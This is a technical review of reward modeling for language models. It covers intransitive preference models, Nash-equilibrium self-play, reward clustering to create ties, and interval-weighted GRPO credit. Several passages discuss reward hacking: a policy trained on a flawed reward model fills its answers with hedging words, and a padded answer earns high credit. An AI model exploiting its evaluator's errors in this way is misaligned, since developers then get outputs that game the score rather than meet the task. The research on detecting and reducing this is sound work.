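When a language model acts as a judge, the order in which it sees the answers can create a false cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that models that read both answers together make predictions that depend heavily on which comes first, even when developers shuffle the order in training. Suppose a judge has no preference among three answers but picks the first one shown 60 per cent of the time. If the tester always shows a before b, b before c, and c before a, the results form a cycle whose log-odds sum to 1.22. Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes the cycle.

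### Models that can represent cycles

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues gives each answer an embedding, a list of several numbers, and computes the log-odds for a pair from both lists. In the smallest version, each answer has two numbers, which define an arrow on a plane. The log-odds that a beats b are

$$s(a,b)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1,$$

which is the product of the arrows' lengths times the sine of the angle from a to b. Three arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the next, form a cycle in which every answer beats the next 70 per cent of the time. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, the ordinary difference between two scores.

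Intervals can't represent cycles because of the rule for comparing them. The amount of information per item isn't the reason, since an interval also consists of two numbers.

With larger embeddings, the model uses more planes and sums the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per answer, it can reproduce any table of log-odds for a finite set of answers. Models that read two answers together can also represent cycles, but they must run once for every pair, which means 45 runs for ten answers. The General Preference Model needs ten runs, one to embed each answer.

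On datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models were right on between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a three-item cycle right, so 62.9 per cent is close to the maximum, although Zhang and colleagues liken the scalar models to random guessing. The test doesn't measure how often people's preferences form such cycles.

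On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the embedding model built on the small language model Gemma 2B scored 82.3 per cent at its best embedding size, compared with 74.9 for a scalar model built on the same base. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the General Preference Model may be unable to represent a cycle together with an answer that beats every member of it. With two numbers per answer, it never can. The two numbers define an arrow, and the arrows of all the answers that lose to the best one lie within the same half-turn from it. Within a half-turn, the order of the angles is a ranking, so those answers can't form a cycle. Larger embeddings can represent some of these cases, but for any fixed size, there are cycles that can't be represented together with an answer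 that beats every member.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the embedding:

$$s(a,b)=r(a)-r(b)+\text{cyclic part}(a,b).$$

The cyclic part is bounded, so a high enough score can put one answer above any cycle. If the cyclic part never exceeds 1 and the best answer scores 5 points higher than the others, it beats each of them at least 98 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues compared the three models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers in most categories. The table gives average accuracy for the best embedding size:

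| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The General Preference Model has lost nearly all of the large advantage it had on the earlier benchmark. The hybrid's lead is also hard to interpret, because changing details of its design affects accuracy by about as much. For example, removing one constraint from a larger Llama-based version raised its accuracy to 71.25 per cent, above the full model's best result.

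The size of the cyclic part also doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are. The cyclic part separates cleanly from the score only if the embeddings average zero, and Huang and colleagues found that in the trained model they don't. The cyclic part can therefore contain some of the ordinary ranking.

### Policies as equilibria of a game

In a cycle, every answer loses to another, so no answer is undominated. Huang and colleagues describe a line of work, beginning with Nash learning from human feedback in 2024, that replaces the search for a best answer with a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The aim is to find a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer, that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

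For the three annotators' cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer 1/3 of the time. Against an opponent that always gives *a*, it wins 1/2 of the time with *a*, 1/3 with *b* and 2/3 with *c*, which averages 1/2. A policy that always gives *a* would lose 2/3 of the time to one that always gives *c*. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer.

An equilibrium can differ sharply from a ranking by scores. Suppose a beats b 80 per cent of the time, b beats c 60 per cent, and c beats a 60 per cent. If each pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks a first because it has the highest average win rate. In equilibrium, a player chooses c 60 per cent of the time and a and b 20 per cent each, because choosing a more often would let an opponent win more than half the time by choosing c.

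Developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play. In each round the language model generates several answers, the preference model estimates how often each beats the others, and training makes the answers that win often more likely. Both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium, but they don't prove this for the last policy. The guaranteed bound on the gap to equilibrium shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The experiments compare policies after only three rounds.

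After the third round, the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with their general model had higher win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in all four comparisons than those trained with a scalar reward. But the general model's policies gave answers that were 17 to 65 per cent longer. After a correction for length, the policies trained with a scalar reward had higher win rates in all four.

Huang and colleagues used the hybrid model to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and report a length-corrected win rate of 52.2 per cent, compared with 48.8 for self-play with a scalar reward. However, they also changed the training schedule, starting with extra weight on the score and moving gradually towards the full model. Language models judged the answers, so these results don't show that the hybrid captured cycles in human preferences.

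### The cost of learning each pair separately

If people's preferences do fit a score, a model that allows for cycles needs more data to learn them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) shows this for K answers with n labels for every pair. It assumes that the true probability of choosing i over j is 1/2 + r(i) − r(j), where r is the score. This is a linear version of the Bradley–Terry rule.

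One way to estimate this probability is to use only the n labels for that pair. The other is to estimate each answer's score from its results against all K − 1 others and take the difference. Formenti and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest error for each method, and the bound for separate pairs is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 labels per pair and 95 per cent confidence, their formulas give these limits, in percentage points:

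| Answers | Separate pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 |

In this example the actual error is also larger, which a larger upper bound alone doesn't prove. When all the win rates are close to one half, estimating each pair's win rate separately gives a standard error √(K/2) times the one from scores. With 50 answers and 100 labels per pair, the standard error is 5 percentage points instead of 1.

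When no score fits the preferences, estimating each pair separately can be more accurate than fitting a score. In the three annotators' cycle, a score is wrong by 17 percentage points on every pair however much data there is, and separate estimates become more accurate after about ten labels per pair. In Xing's Arena data, a score was off by only about two points, while a separate estimate from about 200 votes, the average per pair, had a standard error of 3.5 points. A score therefore probably still predicted those votes better, even though the test rejected it.

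The factor of √K doesn't apply directly to the General Preference Model, because an answer's embedding affects all of its comparisons. Formenti and colleagues use their example to argue that general models may be more open to reward hacking, in which a language model exploits its evaluator's errors. They don't measure whether reward hacking happens more often with general models than with scalar rewards.

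That result doesn't cover interval models either, but the same reasoning suggests that intervals avoid most of the added error. A hundred answers have 200 endpoints but 4,950 pairs, and every comparison involving an answer helps estimate its interval. In the earlier model with a half-width for each item, ties between a and b depend on h(a) + h(b), so combining a's results against many opponents makes the estimate of h(a) more accurate, as it does for a score. Estimating a second number for each answer should therefore multiply the error by a roughly constant factor, not one that grows with √K.

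This saving requires data with ties, since forced choices give little information about the widths. It also requires fitting all the intervals together. A researcher who first decides each pair from its own labels, then builds intervals from those decisions, needs as many labels as learning the pairs separately would. With few labels per pair, errors in those decisions can even create cycles among items whose true preferences form an interval order.

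## What happens when a reward model treats near-equal answers as ties?

Developers can also keep one score per answer and treat small differences between scores as ties. This takes no new preference data if they already have a reward model. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Discretizing Reward Models* because reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers.

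Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They scored six correct answers and two wrong ones with two published reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM. Seven of the eight answers received these scores:

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
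| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | none | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | none | −21.9 | 0.031 |

"Strýcová" and "Hsieh" are equally correct answers because the two won their title together, but the reward model Skywork V1 scores them 6.5 points apart. It also scores "Farah", a correct answer, below "Sock", a wrong one.

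Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. Both measures use a tolerance ε, the largest difference in score that counts as a tie:

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than ε.
- **Specificity** is the probability that the scores of two equally good answers differ by at most ε.

A reward model with low specificity is oversensitive. On the Wimbledon answers, Skywork V1 with a tolerance of 3 separates 10 of the 12 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, which gives it a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent, but its specificity is only 25 per cent. ArmoRM scores answers on a much smaller scale. With a tolerance of 0.008, its discriminative ability is 58.3 per cent and its specificity is 18.7 per cent.

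Most benchmarks for reward models can't measure oversensitivity because every comparison in them has one answer marked as better. If a test contains no equally good answers, accuracy equals discriminative ability at a tolerance of zero.

### Why no tolerance is good enough

A reward model can do badly on specificity even if it never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and each answer's score is 1 if right or 0 if wrong, plus uniform noise between −½ and ½. Right answers then score between ½ and 1½, and wrong ones between −½ and ½.

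The difference between two independent noise terms lies between −1 and 1, and values near zero are the most likely. For any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that the difference falls below −(1 − ε) is ε²/2. This gives both measures:

1. A right answer leads a wrong one by 1 plus the difference in noise. The lead fails to exceed ε with probability ε²/2, so discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2.
2. Two right answers differ only by noise. The difference exceeds ε in one direction or the other with probability (1 − ε)², so specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)², or ε(2 − ε).

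The average of the two is

$$T(\varepsilon)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon-\tfrac34\varepsilon^2,$$

which is highest at ε = 2/3. Discriminative ability is then 7/9, specificity is 8/9, and their average is 5/6. With no tolerance at all, the average is only 1/2.

No tolerance can do better because two right answers can have scores almost 1 apart, while a right answer and a wrong one can have nearly the same score. A single cut at ½, which changes every score above ½ to 1 and every other score to 0, makes both measures perfect.

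That perfect result depends on the generous assumptions that noise never carries an answer across the cut and that the developer knows where to put it. Viswanathan and colleagues also consider normally distributed noise, which has no fixed limits. They show that the best cut still has a higher average than any tolerance smaller than the gap between right and wrong, but the advantage can be small. If the standard deviation of the noise is half that gap, their formulas give the cut an average of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the best tolerance. At this noise level, the cut also turns many correctly ordered pairs into ties, so a right answer ranks above a wrong one only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the raw scores.

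### How reward clustering works

In practice nobody knows where the cuts belong, or how many a prompt needs. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with an algorithm called reward clustering, which takes a batch of answers to one prompt and returns a whole number for each:

1. Score every answer with the reward model. Then score it four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2 per cent of the network's units. The spread of these extra scores gives a standard deviation σ for the answer.
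2. For each pair of answers, estimate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. The algorithm treats the two rewards as independent and normally distributed, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²).
3. Start with every answer in its own cluster and merge the most similar clusters first. Allow a merger only if every pair in the combined cluster has a probability above a second chosen value, p*.
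4. Order the clusters by their average score and number them. Each answer's new reward is the number of its cluster.

Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 prompts they wrote themselves. For Skywork V1, they set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. The answers Djokovic and Hsieh, whose scores are 6.9 apart, would pass this test if each score had a standard deviation of 2, because the probability in step 2 would be 86 per cent. With standard deviations of 4, the probability would drop to 71 per cent and the answers would have to go into different clusters.

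Greater uncertainty therefore makes ties less likely in reward clustering, whereas in an interval order a longer interval leaves more pairs undecided. Two answers with identical scores can't share a cluster if both have a standard deviation of 6, because the probability that their rewards are within 10 points of each other is only 76 per cent. They receive different rewards, although their scores give no reason to prefer either.

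### Results on a benchmark with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a set of prompts called Ties, each with several correct answers. A reward model passes the accuracy test on a prompt if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. It passes the margin test if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. The margin test is meant to ensure that being correct affects the score more than which correct answer is given.

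A reward model can pass both tests and still be oversensitive. If two correct answers score 10 and 7 and the best wrong answer scores 3, the gap of 4 exceeds the spread of 3, but training would still favour the first correct answer over the second. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore applied their own measures to the same prompts, treating all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and used a tolerance of about a tenth of the spread. The table gives percentages before and after clustering:

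| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Accuracy on Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 41.4 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 → 56.0 | 93.3 → 85.4 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Clustering raises the average of specificity and discriminative ability for all four models, from 70.8 to 74.9 for Skywork V1 and from 69.2 to 80.6 for GRM. Accuracy falls much further than discriminative ability because one tie between a correct and an incorrect answer makes the whole prompt count as a failure. Whether clustering is an improvement depends on how bad it is to give a wrong answer the same reward as a right one. An equal-weighted average counts this error as much as giving two right answers different rewards.

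The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. In a separate test of how many dropout runs the algorithm needs, the default of four runs gave a specificity of 43.6 per cent instead of 52.5 per cent. This is only slightly higher than the raw model's 42.4 per cent.

Simpler methods did worse on the average. Replacing each score with the mean of four dropout runs left specificity unchanged or lower, which suggests that the score differences between equally good answers are systematic, so averaging doesn't remove them. Splitting each batch at its median score raised specificity to about 60 per cent but cut discriminative ability to about 67 per cent, because correct answers seldom make up exactly half of a batch.

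### Results in training

Oversensitivity matters most if a language model can learn from it. Viswanathan and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then divides each difference by the spread of the group's rewards. If eight equally good answers score between 5.00 and 5.07, this division makes their differences count as much as if the scores ran from 0 to 7. Clustering can give all eight the same reward, so that the algorithm favours none of them.

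Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by building reward models with a deliberate flaw. They trained them on a mix of two kinds of pairs. In some, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both answers were equally correct but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". When hedging pairs made up 20 per cent of the data, a language model trained on the raw scores first improved at the task, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A model trained on clustered rewards hedged less and kept its performance on the task. Clipping extreme scores worked well when hedging pairs made up 10 per cent of the data but failed badly at 20 per cent.

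The main experiment used the four published reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B on 60,000 prompts. It compared raw and clustered rewards 24 times, once for each combination of four reward models, three tests and two strengths of a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Each setting had three runs. Clustered rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and worse by that much in none.

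However, the criterion hides one large drop. These are the scores on MATH, a test of mathematical problems on which the language model scored 47.2 before training:

| Reward model | Weak penalty: raw | Weak penalty: clustered | Strong penalty: raw | Strong penalty: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
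| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

With the strong penalty, Skywork V2 fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after clustering. One of the three runs had started answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That run raised the standard deviation to 28.3, so the drop didn't count as significant. Viswanathan and colleagues note that training on raw scores can fail in the same way.

On MATH, clustering mostly limited the damage from poor reward models. The language model ended up better than it started in five of the eight settings with raw scores and in four with clustered rewards. Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, where it prevented a collapse but still left the model below 47.2. With GRM, strengthening the penalty helped more than clustering, which added only half a point once the penalty was strong.

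All the training runs used the same base model and algorithm, so the results may not carry over to other models or algorithms. Clustering also made training about 15 per cent slower.

### Clusters are weak orders

If a reward model treats two answers as tied whenever their scores differ by less than a fixed tolerance, the result is a semiorder. If it instead groups answers with close scores into clusters and treats each cluster as a tie, the result is a weak order, in which ties are transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C.

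Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the tolerance is 1. Only the first and last differ by more than the tolerance, and every clustering misstates at least one pair. If the algorithm puts all three in one cluster, it loses that difference. If it puts the first and last in separate clusters, the middle answer must get a different reward from at least one of them, although it is within the tolerance of both.

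A better algorithm can't avoid this, because reinforcement learning needs one number per answer and no score can represent the pattern, as with the three cups of coffee.

Clustering also makes a comparison depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose the algorithm merges the closest answers first and lets scores within a cluster differ by at most 1. Two answers with scores of 0.5 and 1.1 then share a cluster. If the batch also includes an answer that scores 0, the answer at 0.5 merges with that one first because it is closer. The answer at 1.1 is too far from 0 to join them, so it now gets a higher reward than the answer at 0.5. With a tolerance, or with any fixed set of intervals, the third answer would not affect how the other two compare.

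Neither problem arises if answers fall into classes of equal value, as right and wrong answers do. Viswanathan and colleagues assume such classes throughout, partly because people can't perceive differences below some limit. But a limit on perception doesn't create classes. Luce's coffee drinker has such a limit, and the cups still form a continuous series with no natural place to divide it. The assumption suits factual questions better than poems or summaries, whose quality can vary by small steps.

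### Training on recorded ties

Clustering infers ties from the scores of a trained reward model. Developers can instead use ties that annotators report, but they usually discard these ties. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs with similar answers before using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

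Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas, which give ties a probability of their own. On translation and summarization, adding tied pairs made the results of ordinary DPO worse, because ordinary DPO has to treat one answer in each pair as the winner. Adding the same pairs did not make the results of the two modified versions worse. For translation, a tied pair was the two outputs with the closest scores on an automatic measure of quality. The ties for summarization did not come from people either.

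Including ties also kept the language model closer to its starting point. DPO measures the gap between two answers by how much training has changed their relative probabilities, so a gap of zero means no change. If the original model is twice as likely to write answer a as answer b, training on a tie between them pushes the new model to keep that ratio.

In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie is most likely when the gap between two scores is exactly zero. Each recorded tie therefore pulls the scores together, even if they are already within the threshold, and only comparisons in which people picked a winner can keep them apart. Pulling the scores toward equality goes further than the annotator's report, which may only mean that the difference was too small to notice.

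Liu and colleagues try to make use of older datasets that have no ties. Forced choices make the gaps between answers look smaller than they are, so the paper adds a correction to the training formula to undo this. But the correction requires a value for the threshold for a tie, which is hard to estimate from forced choices alone. They also tested training on ties directly, using ties labeled by language models because few datasets contain ties from people.

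Some datasets record how much better one answer is than another. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives a general definition of such feedback, which includes the usual choice between two answers as the two-level case. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to 3 for "significantly better", with 0 for answers that are about equal.

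The model learns thresholds that divide the possible gaps between two scores into seven bands. In the version that worked best, the bands are symmetric around zero. The model assumes that an annotator perceives the gap with some random noise and reports the band that the perceived gap falls into. With only three bands, this is the Rao–Kupper model. Without the noise, each positive threshold would define its own semiorder, so the same scores would determine which answers are at least slightly better than others and which are much better.

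Afsharrad and colleagues compared this version with three existing methods that set the importance of each level by hand. They trained three language models on two datasets and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations. One of its best results was 84.3 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 80.2 for the strongest older method. In another combination, it scored 76.8 and an older method scored 80.7.

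Predicting how strongly people prefer an answer proved harder than predicting which one they prefer. On 448 test examples, the model predicted the exact level 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 and 85 per cent on the validation data. When Afsharrad and colleagues added thresholds to reward models already trained with other researchers' methods, the best exact score was 16.1 per cent, only slightly better than guessing among seven levels. Thresholds added to a reward model that has not learned from graded answers may not match what people consider equal.

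The paper also reports that the model's errors on RewardBench were much less severe. When it preferred the wrong answer, the average score gap was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the scores, because the training method penalises large thresholds and so discourages large gaps.

Afsharrad and colleagues use thresholds to divide the gaps between scores, but the scores themselves remain continuous. If a developer trains a language model on those scores, two answers in the "about equal" band still receive different rewards. Learning from ties can shrink this difference but doesn't remove it. Viswanathan and colleagues nonetheless describe reward models of this kind as structurally identical to their own discretized ones.

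### What the discarded differences are for

Clustering answers preserves the order of the clusters but not the distances between them. Suppose a catastrophic answer, a mediocre one and a good one fall into three clusters, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that gives the good answer half the time and the catastrophic one the other half has the same average reward as a policy that always gives the mediocre answer, however bad the catastrophe is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses a similar choice between a risky action and a safe one to argue that a reward model should learn how strong preferences are.

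The strength of a preference can also help determine the order of answers. If a is much better than c but only slightly better than b, then b must be better than c, even if nobody has compared b and c. Kaufmann and colleagues' method ranks comparisons by preference strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. It uses only the ranking, and it ranks comparisons only within groups where the signal of strength means the same thing, such as the response times of one annotator.

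Kaufmann and colleagues' results depend on how they measured the strength of a preference. When they used agreement among the dataset's four annotations for each pair of answers, the score on *RewardBench 2* rose by 3.0 points over a Bradley–Terry model. When they used the annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear, the gain was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help. The method currently discards ties, but Kaufmann and colleagues suggest including them as evidence of a small difference. The approach is compatible with treating some answers as equal, since a tie is the weakest possible preference.

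Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, defend scores for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that the distances between scores don't need to be right, because a reward model only has to put answers in the correct order. Correct order is enough when a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not when training compares average rewards, which also depend on the distances.

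No reward model can satisfy their condition if two different answers are equally good. The condition also requires the product of the true difference and the estimated difference to be positive for any two different answers, and when the true difference is zero, the product is zero whatever the reward model does. This gap is mostly harmless when a developer only keeps the highest-scoring answer, because any of several equally good answers will do. But reinforcement learning repeats an arbitrary preference among them over thousands of updates, which can lead a language model to overuse a word such as "possibly".

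## How can reward intervals be used to train a model?

A developer can keep a reward interval for each answer and let the interval's width affect how strongly training favours that answer. Reward clustering instead reduces uncertain scores to a few classes before the training algorithm uses them. Keeping intervals suits algorithms that compare several answers to the same prompt, because they already use differences between rewards.

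### Credit within a group

GRPO, the algorithm in the clustering experiments, gives each answer in a group of G a credit, usually called its advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive credit more likely and answers with negative credit less likely. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the credit depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others for that prompt. A reward of 0.7 can therefore earn positive credit in a weak group and negative credit in a strong one.

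*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies two biases in this method. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, and the division by σᵣ gives some questions more weight than others. If a checker marks eight answers right or wrong, dividing by σᵣ doubles every credit when four are right and roughly triples it when seven are. A variant called Dr.GRPO removes both divisions, so the credit is simply rᵢ − r̄. This difference is also an average over pairs:

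$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_i-r_j).$$

A developer can therefore weaken the doubtful comparisons in a group and leave the others alone.

### How conformal calibration produces an interval

Rewards often come from a judge, a language model that rates answers. A developer could ask the judge how sure it is, but *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) lists self-reported confidence among the methods that often suffer from bias or overconfidence. Conformal calibration measures the judge's errors instead. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a simple version:

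1. Collect n answers that have both a judge's score and a trusted rating.
2. For each answer, calculate the distance between the two.
3. Choose a miss rate α. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Give each new answer an interval that extends this distance on either side of its score.

With 99 answers and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the interval extends above and below the score by the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.2, a new answer with a score of 0.7 gets the interval [0.5, 0.9]. If the new answer is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted. It is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

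All the intervals in this version have the same length, so they define a semiorder. Other versions predict a separate length for each answer, which allows any interval order.

The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all answers, so it can hold even if the intervals contain the trusted rating for every easy answer but only half of the hard ones, provided a fifth of the answers are hard. Like the leaderboard's confidence level, it also applies to one interval at a time. If each interval missed its rating independently of the others, all the intervals in a group of eight would contain their ratings only 43 per cent of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover the order of two answers either. Two intervals that don't overlap give the right order if both contain their ratings, but such pairs are not a random sample, and their intervals may miss more often than average.

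High coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful, because an interval that spans the whole scale always contains the true score. When GPT-4o mini rated answers to reasoning problems from 1 to 5, one standard method in Sheng and colleagues' tests produced intervals that averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points wide. The scale is only 4 points long, so any two intervals wider than 2 points must overlap, and an interval order would leave almost every pair undecided. Results were much better when the model rated the factual consistency of summaries, where another method reached 91 per cent coverage with an average width of 0.69.

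### Weighting each answer

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use interval widths to weaken the credit of uncertain answers. Their method, UARM, trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of an answer's reward and calibrates an interval from them. It converts the interval's width into a noise variance nᵢ². It then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real variation, s². The credit is

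$$A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

In one example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good, concise answer scores 8, while a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. GRPO gives the good answer a credit of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. UARM assigns the padded answer a wide reward interval, so its credit falls almost to zero.

However, the good answer still has negative credit. UARM multiplies each credit by a positive number and leaves the mean at 9, so it can't change whether an answer counts as above or below average. With UARM, training no longer rewards the padded answer but still discourages the good one.

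Pan and colleagues tested the reward model but not its use in training. On three datasets, they selected the half of the answers with the least estimated uncertainty and compared the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. UARM explained 54.3 per cent of the variance on the first dataset, compared with 52.7 for the best alternative, and 98.5 per cent on the third, compared with 95.5. In the abstract, they also claim less reward hacking, but they didn't measure it in these tests, and they leave broader tests of training to future work.

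### Weighting each pair

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, apply the weights to comparisons instead. If cᵢ is the midpoint of an answer's interval and hᵢ is half its width, the credit is

$$A_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

where λ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. A wide interval on either side weakens the comparison. If every interval is a single point, all the weights are 1 and the formula gives the same credits as Dr.GRPO.

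Their worked example has three answers with intervals of [0.30, 1.00], [0.50, 0.56] and [0.40, 0.46]. It supposes that the true rewards are 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40, so answer 2 is slightly better than answer 1. The table gives the credits with λ = 1, and adds a rule that is not in the paper and counts only pairs whose intervals don't overlap:

| Basis for credit | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
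| True rewards | +0.040 | +0.060 | −0.100 |
| Midpoints | +0.113 | −0.007 | −0.107 |
| Range-GRPO | +0.082 | +0.002 | −0.085 |
| Non-overlapping pairs only | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |

Answer 2's midpoint is 0.12 below answer 1's and 0.10 above answer 3's. These differences are weighted by 1/1.38 and 1/1.06, so they contribute −0.087 and +0.094. Their sum divided by three is +0.002. Range-GRPO therefore gives answer 2 the correct sign, which UARM could not do with the same midpoints. But answer 1 still gets over 30 times as much credit as answer 2, and answer 2 would come first only if λ were below 0.03.

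Range-GRPO uses the widths of the intervals but not the interval order. Answer 1's interval overlaps the other two, so an interval order leaves those two comparisons undecided, whereas Range-GRPO gives each 72 per cent of its full weight. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the half-widths of two intervals add up to at most 1, so with λ = 1 every comparison keeps at least half its weight.

The non-overlap rule gives each answer a credit equal to the number of answers it beats minus the number that beat it, all divided by G. Here the only decided pair is answer 2 over answer 3, because 0.50 exceeds 0.46. The better answer in a decided pair always gets more credit because, by transitivity, it also beats everything the other answer beats, and anything that beats it also beats the other answer.

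Like clustering, the non-overlap rule gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent every undecided pair as a tie. Answers 1 and 2 are an undecided pair, but they get 0 and 1/3 because only answer 2 beats answer 3. If they were the only answers in the group, the rule would give both zero, while Range-GRPO would still favour answer 1.

The constant λ can bring Range-GRPO closer to either extreme. If λ is very small, each comparison counts in proportion to the distance between the two intervals' midpoints divided by hᵢ + hⱼ. This ratio is above 1 when the intervals don't overlap (a decided pair) and at most 1 when they do (an undecided pair). If λ is very large, every weight is close to 1 and only the midpoints matter.

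### Results of Range-GRPO

Lee and colleagues first used a toy task in which GPT-2, a small language model, picks one of ten words. A hidden rule ranks the words mostly by length, and the reward falls from 1.0 for the first word to 0.1 for the last. The labelled data served only to build the intervals. The table shows how often the trained model picked the top word, with the standard deviation over three runs:

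| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Range-GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 39.4 ± 7.7 |
| Midpoints | 31.8 ± 14.1 |
| Lower ends | 30.3 ± 7.7 |
| Upper ends | 29.8 ± 4.8 |
| UARM | 20.4 ± 3.6 |

Lee and colleagues used Dr.GRPO to train on the midpoints, lower ends and upper ends of the intervals, and it did better than GRPO for all three. Range-GRPO's lead of 7.6 points over midpoints has a standard error of about 9, so these runs don't establish that pairwise weights help. Range-GRPO also had an extra setting to tune, λ. Lee and colleagues tried five values of λ on separate validation data, and the smallest did best.

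The 19-point gap to UARM is almost four standard errors. One possible reason for it is that UARM's credits shrink towards zero when the estimated noise exceeds the variance of the group's rewards. The average interval width in the UARM runs was 0.43, which UARM's formula converts into a noise variance of about 0.07. The true rewards of the ten words have a variance of only 0.08, and predicted rewards usually vary less than true ones.

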